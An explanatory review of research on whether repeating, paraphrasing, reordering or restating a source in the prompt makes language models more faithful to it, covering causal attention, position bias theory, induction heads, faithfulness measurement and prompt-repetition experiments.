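# Does repeating or re-presenting context make language models more faithful to their sources?

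## What faithfulness to a source means, and the ways a source can be presented again

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, predicting each token from the text before it. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens are about 75 English words. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write: instructions, a question, and any accompanying documents.

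A language model can draw an answer from its training or from a document in the prompt. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text and retains many of the facts in that text, so it can name the capital of Germany from the question alone. An answer that a model gives from training, with no document in the prompt, is a memorised answer.

The other place is the prompt. A user may paste in a contract, or a system may look for documents on the user's behalf. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) named the second arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search program compares the question with a collection of documents and places the best-matching passages in the prompt with the question, and the model then writes its answer. The operator can update the system by replacing the documents, without retraining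 the model, but the answers depend on the quality of what the search returns, as Anthropic's *Glossary* points out. The source is the text in the prompt that an answer should rest on, whether the user or the system supplied it.

Most language models process a prompt using causal attention, which lets each token draw on itself and the tokens before it, but not on later ones. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers that represents the token in its setting, and attention mixes information from other tokens into that list. In the decoder (the text-generating part) of the design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the program blocks later positions by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. The answer comes last, so its tokens can draw on the whole prompt, but the early tokens of the prompt cannot. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026),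 in *PARTREP*, describe the result as an asymmetry in which later tokens have the richer context.

### Faithfulness and accuracy

Faithfulness is the degree to which an answer sticks to what the source supports, whether or not the source is true. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, however the model reached them. When the source is true and contains the answer, a faithful answer is also correct, so the two measures are easy to confuse.

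When a source is false, an answer cannot be both faithful to it and correct. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave models short structured facts, some of them deliberately false, and told the models to use only those facts and keep every value unchanged. One false entry dated the Battle of White Mountain, which took place in 1620, to 2013. Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, wrote the correct year, 1620, but the faithful answer was 2013.

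An answer can also be unfaithful because it adds something the source does not mention. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. If the retrieved policy does not mention it, "yes" is unfaithful even if the subscription does include it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) had already distinguished two failures in news summaries, distorting what the document contains and adding what it does not, and had examined how much of the unfaithful material was still true.

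Which outcome matters more depends on the use. A student who wants to know when the battle took place is better off with the unfaithful answer. A company that answers from its own policy documents has good reason to want the faithful one, since terms differ between plans and change over time, and an auditor can check a faithful answer by reading the documents alone. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires faithfulness in the strict sense, so a model must not bring in outside knowledge even where that knowledge conflicts with the document.

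### Four forms of re-presentation

Suppose a lease has three clauses. The first sets the rent at 900 euros a month, the second raises it by a tenth in March, and the third exempts tenants over 65 from the increase. What does Ana, aged 70, pay in April?

The lease supports one answer, 900 euros, but anyone who overlooks the last clause will get 990. Under causal attention, if the question follows the lease, the model processes the words about the increase before it reaches the exception, and the whole lease before it reaches Ana's age. The answer's tokens can still draw on all of this text. Re-presentation means giving the model the same content again or in another place, and the lease can be re-presented in four ways.

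Exact repetition is a word-for-word second copy of some or all of the prompt. The basic template in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) repeats the entire prompt, so the model would receive lease, question, lease, question. The rent clause in the second copy comes after the exception and Ana's age, so its tokens can draw on both. A partial copy might contain only the question, or only the clause about tenants over 65. Because a full copy doubles the length of the prompt, Widjaja and colleagues append only scattered tokens, the ones their method rates as hardest to predict from the preceding text. Some copies are unintentional. According to *When More Becomes Less* (2026), exact and near-exact duplicates can enter prompts when RAG systems join passages that share a source document.

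A paraphrase restates the content in other words. After the lease, for example, the prompt might add that tenants older than 65 keep paying the old rent. Unlike copying, paraphrasing can change the meaning. "Tenants aged 65 and over" looks like the same rule but would also include a tenant who is exactly 65. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) guard against this in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* by accepting a paraphrase only if a separate model finds that it and the original statement imply each other.

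Reordering moves passages within the prompt without adding text. The exception could go at the start of the lease, or the question could go before the lease so that the model processes Ana's age before any of the clauses.

In a restatement, the model quotes or summarises part of the source before it answers. For example, it might write "The March clause is void for tenants over 65", then that Ana is 70, and then the answer, 900 euros. The restatement comes after the whole prompt and immediately before the answer. Because the model generates it, the restatement can be wrong, and a summary that leaves out the exception leads to the wrong answer, 990 euros. Some models restate without being told to. Leviathan and colleagues observe that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often learn in training to repeat parts of the user's request.

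None of these forms adds evidence. Ana's rent rises by the same amount whether her lease prints the March clause once or twice. A model that is more likely to answer 990 because the increase appears more often in the prompt shows repetition bias, a preference for a claim based on how often it appears, without new evidence for it.

### How researchers measure faithfulness

One way to test faithfulness is to give the model a source that contradicts its memorised answer, which is called a knowledge conflict. The experimenter first asks each question with no source. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), the prompt tells the model to use only its own knowledge, and the analysis of whether misleading text overrides memory includes only the questions the model answers correctly at this stage. The experimenter then supplies a passage with a different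 answer. In an example from Li and colleagues, the memorised number of episodes in a season of the television series *Chicago Fire* is 23 and the planted passage gives 15, so a model that replies 15 has followed the source. Because the passage is fixed and no search takes place, the search program cannot cause a failure. *FIDES* (2026) gives this as its reason for preferring the design to ordinary question-answering tests.

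The reply 23 is harder to interpret than it looks. Li and colleagues point out that a model may fail to understand a long passage and fall back on memory for that reason, which produces the same answer as a model that understood the passage and overrode it. Models also differ in what they have memorised, and one that never learned the fact has nothing to override. To correct for this, they ask seven paraphrases of each question without a source, group the answers that agree, and compute a memory strength

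$$S = p_1 \log p_1 + p_2 \log p_2 + \dots + p_m \log p_m,$$

where $m$ is the number of groups and $p_1$ to $p_m$ are the shares of the seven answers that fall into each group. Seven identical answers give 0, the maximum. Seven different answers give about −1.95 with natural logarithms. The score measures consistency, so a model that repeats the same mistake seven times also counts as having a strong memory.

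A planted contradiction would not catch the most likely error about the lease. No model has memorised Ana's rent, so a model that answers 990 has used the source but misread it.

Checking an answer claim by claim can catch that error. Yu and colleagues' procedure splits the answer into self-contained claims, and a language model judge labels each one as entailed by the source, contradicted by it, or baseless. A single contradicted or baseless claim makes the whole answer unfaithful. The judge checks short passages of the source first and then the full text, because later text can overturn what one passage seems to support. In the lease example, the rent and March clauses together support 990 euros, but the exception cancels that support.

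The weak point in measuring faithfulness this way is the judge model. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Tao, Das and colleagues (2025) compared judge models with human ratings of 320 answers. The two judges they selected, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, matched the humans about 76% and 72% of the time. Roughly 79% of the answers were grounded in their documents, so a judge that approved everything would have matched more often than either. The researchers therefore ranked the judges by a score that gives grounded and ungrounded answers equal weight. Judge errors may also fall unevenly across the conditions of an experiment, which would bias the comparison between them. Kochelka and colleagues had two judges rate the same outputs on a five-point scale, and the estimated drop in rating from giving a model false facts was 0.05 points under one judge and 0.18 under the other. The second judge was within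 one point of the human ratings in 81% of cases, but that figure doesn't show whether its errors differ between conditions.

Human labels are not a fixed standard either. Yu and colleagues report that when annotators re-examined 408 answers from RAGTruth, a widely used collection, the number of passages marked as unfaithful rose from 86 to 865.

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, altered a year in biographies of well-known people and asked a model to break the text into claims. When the instructions invited corrections, 4.3% of the claims contradicted the text with a fact the model remembered. Under neutral instructions the figure was at most 0.2 to 0.5%, and most of the flagged cases Yen inspected from the two most ordinary prompts were false alarms. The problem is rare, but a model that corrects a wrong year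 without flagging it hides an error that the check should find.

A reply can also pass claim checking by saying very little. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why revenue fell and receives the reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report supports every word of this reply, but the user learns nothing from it. Their benchmark uses a separate check to disqualify such replies. In Ana's case, an equivalent reply would be that she pays the rent due under her lease.

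In the remaining method, the model cites a passage for each sentence, and a checker tests whether the passage supports the sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that passing this test does not show that the model used the passage. A model can answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then find a passage that agrees and cite it. The citation is correct, and the output is identical to that of a model that used the passage. They call a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This is stricter than faithfulness as defined above, because it concerns how the answer was produced as well as what it contains.

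Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, test for the causal link by tampering with the passages. Their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about the actor. They then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into the plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the plot summary, although the original article was still in the prompt. On one set of Wikipedia questions, this happened for 52 of 371 claims. An ordinary check of the first citation would have revealed no problem. However, because the altered summary contains words from the answer, a moved citation is better evidence that citations follow matching words than of where the answer came from.

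### Why a benchmark score is not enough

Question-answering benchmarks usually report accuracy. According to *RARE* (2026), a RAG system's accuracy depends on the quality of the search, how well the model uses the retrieved text, and what the model has memorised. A higher score can come from any of these, but only the model's use of the retrieved text bears on faithfulness.

Accuracy and faithfulness can move in opposite directions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model scored about six points higher with no source than with the passages its search had retrieved. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers from memory, but with the retrieved passages in the prompt it replied that it did not have enough information. The comparison is not exact, because only the prompts with passages could include the instruction to answer from the context alone.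 A test with true passages on unrelated topics avoids this problem. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, which followed its instructions but gave it an accuracy of zero.

Training a model to give correct answers does not seem to make it more faithful to its sources. Khan and Bhuyan took three search agents that had been trained from the same model with rewards for correct final answers, and compared them with that original model. The agents' citations were no more faithful than the original model's, and the study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points.

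Higher accuracy after re-presentation also does not necessarily mean greater faithfulness. Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating the prompt raises accuracy, but most of their benchmarks include no source passage, so they can't measure faithfulness to one. The second copy of the prompt may have helped the model understand the question or retrieve a fact from memory.

Accuracy is a sign of faithfulness when the model cannot answer from memory and the source is true. *RARE* approximates these conditions by separating out the questions that the model gets wrong from memory and for which the search found all the evidence. Ana's rent meets both conditions, provided the lease is genuine. If giving the model a second copy of the source corrected its answers to many such questions, as in changing Ana's rent from 990 euros to 900, the rise in accuracy would also be a rise in faithfulness.

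## Theory: why a second copy or a different position could change the answer

A second copy of a lease adds no information, but it can change what a model computes, because under causal attention the tokens in the second copy can attend to more text than those in the first.

If the prompt contains Ana's lease once, only a few words about rent come before the "900" in the first clause. The list of numbers that represents this token can encode that it is a monthly rent in euros, but not that the rent goes up in March, that tenants over 65 are exempt, or that Ana is 70, because all of this comes later. A transformer, the design that most language models share, repeats the attention step in a stack of layers, but adding more layers does not remove this limit.

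If the whole prompt appears twice, the list for the second "900" can record that this is the rent Ana still pays in April. Repetition makes this possible but doesn't guarantee that a model will compute it.

Even with one copy, the answer's tokens can draw on the whole prompt. Widjaja and colleagues make a similar point about the prompt's last token, which they consider the least useful one to repeat because it has already attended to all the others. But with one copy, only the few positions at the end of the prompt and in the answer can combine the clauses with Ana's age, and those positions have to draw on lists that the model computed before it reached the question. A second copy lets the model do some of this combining at many other positions. This may matter little for three short clauses but more for a long lease full of cross-references.

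### What a second copy costs

Each token attends to itself and to every token before it, so a prompt of $n$ tokens involves

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

pairs of tokens. For a prompt of 30 tokens that makes 465 pairs. Two copies have 60 tokens and 1,830 pairs, roughly four times as many.

The 1,830 pairs consist of 465 inside the first copy, 465 inside the second, and 900 that link a token in the second copy to one in the first. Only 435 of those 900 link a token to words that come after it in the original text, which causal attention blocks when there is one copy. The second copy adds 1,365 pairs, and fewer than a third of them give a token access to words it could not use before.

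Memory use grows more slowly. For every token in the prompt, the model stores two sets of numbers per layer, called keys and values, to avoid recomputing them for each word of the answer. A second copy of the prompt doubles the number of keys and values stored for it.

Repeating the whole prompt often increases total computation less than fourfold, because much of the work in each layer is done separately for each token and so only doubles. When Widjaja and colleagues repeated short benchmark prompts in full for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the computation per prompt rose from about 1.55 to 3.14 trillion operations. Attention makes up more of the work in longer prompts, so the ratio moves from two towards four. Repeating only 15% of the tokens would multiply the attention work by $1.15^2$, or about 1.3, and choosing which tokens to repeat would add further computation.

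### Evidence from sentence embeddings

*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) tested whether words in a second copy pick up later context. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text, so a search program can compare texts by comparing their embeddings. A common way to make one is to average the lists of numbers that the model produces for each token. Under causal attention, this works badly for sentences that start alike. "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings" have the same first three words, and the lists for those words are identical in both sentences, so the average exaggerates how similar the sentences are.

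Their remedy was to give the model each sentence twice, with an instruction to rewrite or repeat it, and to average over the second copy only. They call the result an echo embedding. In their most direct test, Springer and colleagues gave the open model Mistral-7B three sentences that began with the same words. The second sentence's ending paraphrased the first's, and the third's ending had a different meaning. They averaged over only the shared opening words in the second copy. With a single copy, those words would have produced identical numbers for all three sentences. In the second copy, the openings of the two sentences that meant the same were typically closer to each other than to the third, and this difference can only have come from the endings.

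In another test, they used the last token's list as the embedding instead of an average. Accuracy was high on clean sentences, though lower than with echo embeddings, and poor once they added a single random token to the end of each sentence. The objection is right that the last token can draw on the whole sentence, but its list depends heavily on the words nearest to it.

On a standard collection of embedding tasks, echo embeddings beat single-copy embeddings by more than 9% with no further training, but by only about 0.7% after the researchers trained both kinds to judge similarity. A model may therefore learn to do without most of the help a second copy gives. The experiment shows that later context can reach earlier words, but it did not test whether a model's answers follow a source more closely as a result.

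### Models with a fixed memory

Recurrent language models, such as Mamba and RWKV, have a stronger reason to need a second copy. They process the text in order, updating a memory of fixed size, and can use only what is still in that memory when they answer. A transformer stores keys and values for every token, so its answer can draw on any word of the lease. If the lease comes before the question, a recurrent model has to select what to keep without the question to guide it. A full lease would also cover the deposit, pets and bicycles, and nothing in it would indicate that the tenant's age will matter. As Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) point out in *Just read twice*, a model that gets the question first may need to keep just one fact.

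They make the argument precise with set disjointness, a problem from computer science. A program receives two sets of numbers, A and then B, one number at a time, and must decide whether they have a number in common. If A has eight numbers and B has four, the program has to store all eight to check B's numbers against them. If B came first, it would need to store only four. When the input is repeated in the order A, B, A, B, the program can ignore the first A, store B's four numbers, and check the second A against them.

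Arora and colleagues prove that a recurrent model that receives the input $p$ times needs a memory of at least

$$\Omega\left(\frac{\min(|A|, |B|)}{p}\right)$$

bits, where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the sizes of the sets and $\Omega$ means "at least in proportion to". Without repetition, the corresponding bound depends on the larger set. They also show that a variant of a recurrent design called Based can solve the problem with two copies and a memory in proportion to the smaller set. Repetition does not rescue every design, however. For models built from gated convolutions, such as Hyena and H3, the bound still depends on the larger set when the prompt appears twice.

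A second copy also adds less computation in a recurrent model than in one with ordinary attention, because a recurrent model's computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. In their timing test with prompts of 32,768 tokens, a second copy raised the processing time for Based from 4.5 to 9.0 milliseconds. A fast implementation of ordinary attention took 107.8 milliseconds for one copy.

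Repetition raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across 16 recurrent models, and by 8.6 and 10 points in the two transformers in the same comparison. A transformer has no fixed-size memory to fill, so the memory argument cannot explain the transformers' gains.

### Why position might matter

Causal attention also gives different positions in the prompt different roles. Position bias is a change in a passage's effect on the answer caused only by where the passage appears. In its best-known form, called "lost in the middle", models use evidence in the middle of a long prompt less well than evidence at the start or end, so a graph of performance against position is U-shaped.

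Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain the advantage of the start by the way attention compounds from layer to layer. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and to everything before it. After one layer, the list at the third position is an equal mixture of all three tokens. In the next layer it again takes a third from each position, but those positions now hold mixtures themselves. The first position still holds only the first token, the second position is half first token, and the third is one-third first token. The first token's share at the third position is now

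$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3}\right) \approx 61\%,$$

compared with 28% for the second token and 11% for the third. After another layer it is 79%.

The theorem assumes that the network's weights stay within bounds as layers are added. It also uses the fact that softmax, the function that turns attention scores into attention weights, never gives an allowed token a weight of exactly zero. Under these conditions, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about and even if attention is not equal across tokens.

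Position encodings work against this. They make attention depend on the distance between tokens, usually in favour of nearby ones. For an encoding that lowers the attention score by $m$ for each token of distance, Wu and colleagues calculate that after $t$ layers the most influential token lies about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

tokens back. With 24 layers and $m = 0.1$, that is 228 tokens back, and with $m = 0.5$ it is 37. Doubling the number of layers doubles the distance. Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which the Llama and Qwen models use, has a similar but weaker effect in their analysis, which covers the parts of the encoding that change most slowly with distance.

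The theorem leaves out residual connections. In a real transformer, these connections add each layer's result to a token's existing list of numbers instead of replacing it, so every token keeps some of its original information. Without them, the theory predicts that the first token ends up with all the influence, which does not happen in deep trained models.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, puts the residual connections back and analyses a transformer before any training. Its weights are random, so attention is roughly equal across all the allowed tokens, as in the three-token example. The analysis also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Attention alone gives a token that stands a fraction $x$ of the way through a long prompt an influence on the last position of

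$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

after $H$ layers. With three layers, the influence is 10.6 at the 1% mark, 0.24 halfway through and 0.006 at the 90% mark. Residual connections add a tall spike at the last token. Chowdhury concludes that the U is present before training starts.

The spike at the right end of this U is only one token wide. Before that token, influence in Chowdhury's formula falls from the start of the prompt onward, even with residual connections, so a clause nine-tenths of the way through has less influence than one in the middle. The last token of Ana's prompt belongs to the question, so the spike doesn't increase the influence of any part of the lease. The architecture of an untrained model therefore doesn't explain any advantage that passages near the end of a prompt may have in practice. Chowdhury's measurements suggest that training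 does. In a trained Qwen2-0.5B, the spike had spread over the last 10 to 15% of the tokens.

In an untrained copy of the same model, with 24 layers and 2,048 tokens of text, the formula ranked the positions almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99), and removing RoPE made almost no difference. The dip in the middle remained after training, and the ratio between the most and least influential positions rose from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury leaves open whether training aimed specifically at the middle of the prompt could remove the dip.

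*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) offers a different theory for trained models. It measures how strongly each layer of a trained model mixes in attention compared with the residual connection, and uses this to predict how influence is spread across the prompt. The theory leaves out feed-forward layers and normalisation, and assumes that later tokens attend, on average, to later positions. Under these simplifications, the paper proves that the causal mask moves influence towards the start of the prompt with every layer, while stronger residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens move it towards the end.

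Herasimchyk and colleagues' predictions were off by 0.09 on average across 30 combinations of model and text collection. This error is the distance that the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured profile, as a fraction of the prompt's length. Predictions without residual connections were off by 0.62. Chowdhury objects that mixing strengths taken from trained models cannot show that the architecture alone causes the bias. That is a fair point about where the bias comes from, but it matters less to someone using a trained model. A more practical limitation is that influence is not the same as performance, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval accuracy for future work.

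### Can training remove position bias?

Chowdhury calls "lost in the middle" a structural inevitability of deep transformers. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) reaches a weaker conclusion. Huan and Yuan treat the stack of layers as a continuous flow and follow how training shifts influence between positions. In their analysis, neither the causal mask nor the residual connections force a U for every setting of the weights. The shape also depends on the training data and on how the model turns its final lists into an output. The two results are compatible because Chowdhury's proof covers only random weights, but Huan and Yuan's analysis leaves more room for training to change the outcome.

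Experiments with small models also indicate that the training data matter. Wu and colleagues trained simple networks to look up one of eight items. Networks trained on answers spread evenly over all positions favoured the start, and deeper networks favoured it more strongly. A U-shaped pattern appeared only in networks trained on data in which the answer was always first or last.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model from scratch on lists of 64 items. When the task was to recall the whole list, every model did so almost perfectly, although they tended to begin with the first items. When the task also asked for the last few items separately, the GPT-2 models recalled the start and end of the list better than the middle. The larger Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but now began from both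 ends. A model can therefore treat positions differently without making more mistakes in the middle, at least on an easy task. Salvatore and colleagues also trained T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, and it showed no bias toward the start.

Xiong, Han and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *Prefilling-dLLM* using Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked words over several rounds and lets each token attend to all the others. In their test, it answered perfectly wherever the evidence was placed in prompts of up to about 4,000 tokens. In longer prompts, it did better when the evidence was close to the answer, and the start of the prompt had no advantage. This fits the idea that the causal mask creates the preference for the start, although Dream-7B differs from ordinary models in other ways too.

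Measurements by Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, seem to contradict the claim that depth favours early tokens. They estimated how much each position in a ten-word window contributes to predicting the next word at each layer of four trained models. In deeper layers, the most recent words contributed more, and the modest contribution of the first words shrank. But the scores are for positions within a layer, and by the later layers the last position may already hold information that attention has collected from the start of the text. A high score there therefore does not show that the early words have stopped mattering. A clearer result is that shuffling the words barely changed the pattern of scores (correlation above 0.99), so the bias does not depend on what the text means.

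All of this work concerns prompts with one copy. In a doubled prompt, a clause from the middle of the text appears at the one-quarter and three-quarter marks. Chowdhury's formula gives a rough idea of the effect. With three layers and no residual connections, it gives a clause at the 1% mark of a single copy 44 times the influence of a clause in the middle. In a doubled prompt, the ratio is 14 when the influence of both copies is added together. Repetition would thus reduce the imbalance without removing it, at least in this much simplified, untrained model. Reordering can move the exemption to a favoured position without lengthening the prompt, but another clause then has to take the worse position.

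### Copying circuits

Transformers also contain a mechanism that makes text from the prompt more likely to appear in the answer. Each attention layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the prompt and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

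This takes two heads in different layers. Suppose a letting agent has added a mistaken note to Ana's file that reads "Ana owes 990". In an earlier layer, a previous-token head records in the list for "990" that "owes" came just before it. Once the model has written "Ana owes" in its answer, an induction head in a later layer gives a high weight to tokens marked as following "owes". One of these is "990", so the head makes that number more likely to come next. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a small two-layer model.

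Induction heads copy text regardless of whether it is true. Olsson and colleagues define them by what they do on repeated sequences of random tokens, which cannot be true or false. The head would promote "900" from a correct lease in the same way. A model needs some copying ability like this to quote a source accurately, particularly a figure like Ana's rent that it cannot have memorised.

The number of copies can matter because attention weights are shares of a fixed total. If a file says "Ana owes 900" once and an agent's note in it says "Ana owes 990" once, and both match equally well, each number gets half of the weight that falls on the matches. If the note appears twice, "990" gets two-thirds. This is the simplest form of repetition bias, in which a second copy increases the weight on a claim even if it adds no evidence. In a real model, the weights would also depend on position and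 the surrounding words.

By the same arithmetic, a second copy of the entire prompt does not change the balance, since each number appears twice. The risk comes from partial copies, such as the overlapping passages that a search program may return. The model also adds a copy when it restates the source. If it restates the exemption correctly, copying helps it stay with the lease, but if its summary contains the wrong rent, copying favours the wrong number.

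The evidence that models use this circuit is strongest for small models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and disabled individual heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, disabling induction heads greatly reduced how much the model benefited from earlier text. For large models, they describe their evidence as mainly correlational. They also propose that induction heads complete approximate patterns, where the earlier text resembles the current text but doesn't match it exactly. If so, a paraphrase of the agent's note could add weight much as an exact copy would.

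Induction heads contribute to copying but do not fully account for it. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that all eight small open models in the study had heads that matched repeated patterns strongly, with scores between 0.87 and 0.98, where a random head would score about 0.01. Disabling the strongest such head clearly weakened copying in three of the models but had weak or no significant effects in the GPT-2 family. In one model, disabling the feed-forward part of the same layer did more damage than disabling the head.

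### The size of the effects

In theory, repeating or moving context could help a model use a source better, but repetition could also give text more weight than it deserves. We can't determine from theory alone how large either effect is in a trained model. The 435 additional links in the 30-token example are connections a model could use, and how much it uses them depends on training. The position theories predict how much influence each position has, but a model can treat positions unevenly and still have nearly perfect recall, as Salvatore and colleagues' Llama model did. The calculation for the agent's note assumes that every match is equally good, but a trained model may give a signed lease more or less weight than a note.

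Both effects can occur in the same prompt. Suppose Ana's prompt contains the whole lease twice and the March clause a third time. The second copy of the lease gives the model more opportunities to connect the exemption with the rent, and the third copy of the March clause gives more weight to the increase. None of these theories predicts whether a particular model will then answer 900 or 990.

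## Experiments that repeat the whole prompt or the question

In February and March 2025, Leviathan and colleagues tested seven widely used models on benchmark questions, once with the prompt as written and once with the entire prompt repeated. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek V3. In the main test, the researchers asked the models to answer without reasoning first.

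Five of the benchmarks were public: ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA (school science), MMLU-Pro (harder questions from many subjects), and GSM8K and MATH (mathematics). The first three are multiple choice, and the researchers tested each with the answer options after the question and then before it. They also added two list tasks of their own, making ten set-ups, or 70 comparisons across the seven models.

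Accuracy was significantly higher with two copies in 47 of the 70 comparisons and significantly lower in none. The researchers used McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that the model got right with one form of the prompt and wrong with the other. Suppose there are 20 such questions, and the model gets 15 right only with the doubled prompt and 5 right only with the single one. If repetition had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

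Leviathan and colleagues counted a difference as a win or a loss if it was significant at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. At that threshold, 70 tests of a method with no effect would produce about 3.5 wins and 3.5 losses by chance. The comparisons are not independent, since all seven models answered the same questions, but chance is still not a credible explanation for 47 wins and no losses. We learn less from the other 23 comparisons, because even if repetition had no effect in any of them, we would expect only about one false loss.

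Making the prompt longer did not improve accuracy by itself. The researchers tested this by replacing the second copy with an equal length of periods. A third copy made little difference on most tasks. Repetition did not make the answers longer, and response times stayed about the same except when the Claude models received very long prompts.

The largest gains were on two list tasks. In NameIndex, the prompt lists 50 names and the model has to give the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite got 21.33% of these right with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two. In MiddleMatch, the model has to find the name directly between two given names in a list of 40 entries with many repeats. A third copy often raised accuracy on both tasks well above the level with two.

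This is likely because the question comes before the second list, so the model can pick out the 25th name as it gets there. If so, moving the question in front of a single list might help just as much. Leviathan and colleagues varied the order only in the multiple-choice benchmarks, so they didn't test this on the list task.

### Why the order of the options matters

In the multiple-choice benchmarks, repetition helped more when the options came before the question. One test question asks which combination is a mixture rather than a compound, and the first option is "oxygen and nitrogen in air". If the question comes first, the model can process this option as a candidate mixture. If the options come first, causal attention lets the model do this only in a second copy of the prompt, where the option follows the first copy's question.

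Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested this explanation on reading comprehension. They gave 21 small open models the passage, then the question, then the answer options. When they moved the passage to the end, average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 54.5%.

Unfamiliarity with the second order seems to explain little of the gap. The gap was nearly the same in models with and without instruction training, and showing a model five worked examples in that order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Forgetting the options doesn't seem to explain it either, because the models could repeat them at least as accurately as in the first order. Flan-T5 models, whose encoder lets every token draw on every other, had a gap of only 2.3 points.

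Ok and Lee then kept the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it. Accuracy dropped to 42.5%, lower than when the passage came last. The block itself probably hurt accuracy because the models weren't trained with it, so the drop overstates the effect of order. But it shows that the models rely on attention from the options to the passage when it is available.

### Why reasoning reduces the gain

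When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, most of the benefit disappeared. Repetition won 5 of 28 comparisons and lost 1, with 22 ties. Chance alone would produce about 1.4 wins and 1.4 losses, so a small benefit may remain.

Their explanation is that reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the prompt, so the model has already made a second copy of them. Every reasoning token also comes after the whole prompt, so it can combine the question with the options. Ok and Lee's results fit this account, since step-by-step reasoning cut the gap between their two orders from 14.7 points to 7.5. However, in *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026), accuracy was lowest when the reasoning copied the most from the prompt.

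### Repeating only the question

The results look less consistent when researchers repeat only the question. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the words "Read the question again:" and a second copy of the question. On seven arithmetic benchmarks, this raised the accuracy of davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, by an average of 3.8 percentage points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.2 points with it. ChatGPT improved in 71% of the experiments, but its accuracy on one set of algebra problems fell from 63.8% to 59.5%.

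One of their examples shows the kind of mistake that repeating the problem can correct. Wendi's 20 chickens each get three cups of feed a day. She gives the flock 15 cups in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, which leaves 20 of the day's 60 cups for the last meal. With one copy of the problem, ChatGPT ignored the morning and afternoon amounts, calculated 60 cups for each meal, and answered 60. With two copies, it used both amounts and answered 20.

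Many of the gains are small, though. On GSM8K, repeating the question after the words "Read the question again:" raised ChatGPT's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning from 78.8% to 80.6%, or about 24 more correct answers out of 1,319. Repeating it without those words added only about eight correct answers.

Xu and colleagues also report that when the question was repeated, the share of Llama 2's attention on it during the answer rose from 0.32 to 0.40. That is weak evidence of better understanding, because the prompt contained twice as many question tokens. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at two or three copies of the question and then fell. With more copies, Llama 2 became more likely to write out the question again. Beyond two copies, it also generally became less likely to produce the correct answer.

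Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) found in *Asking Again and Again* that repeating the question made no significant difference to accuracy. They took 500 questions from each of three reading-comprehension datasets and asked each question one, three or five times after the passage. Averaged over the five models and three datasets in their results, accuracy was 73.7% with one copy of the question, 73.8% with three and 73.5% with five.

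The largest rise in any condition was 6 points, for Llama 3.1 on questions without a passage. The significance test pooled all the models, datasets and conditions (p = 0.70), so it could have missed an effect in a single model. But the largest of 120 differences will often be large by chance.

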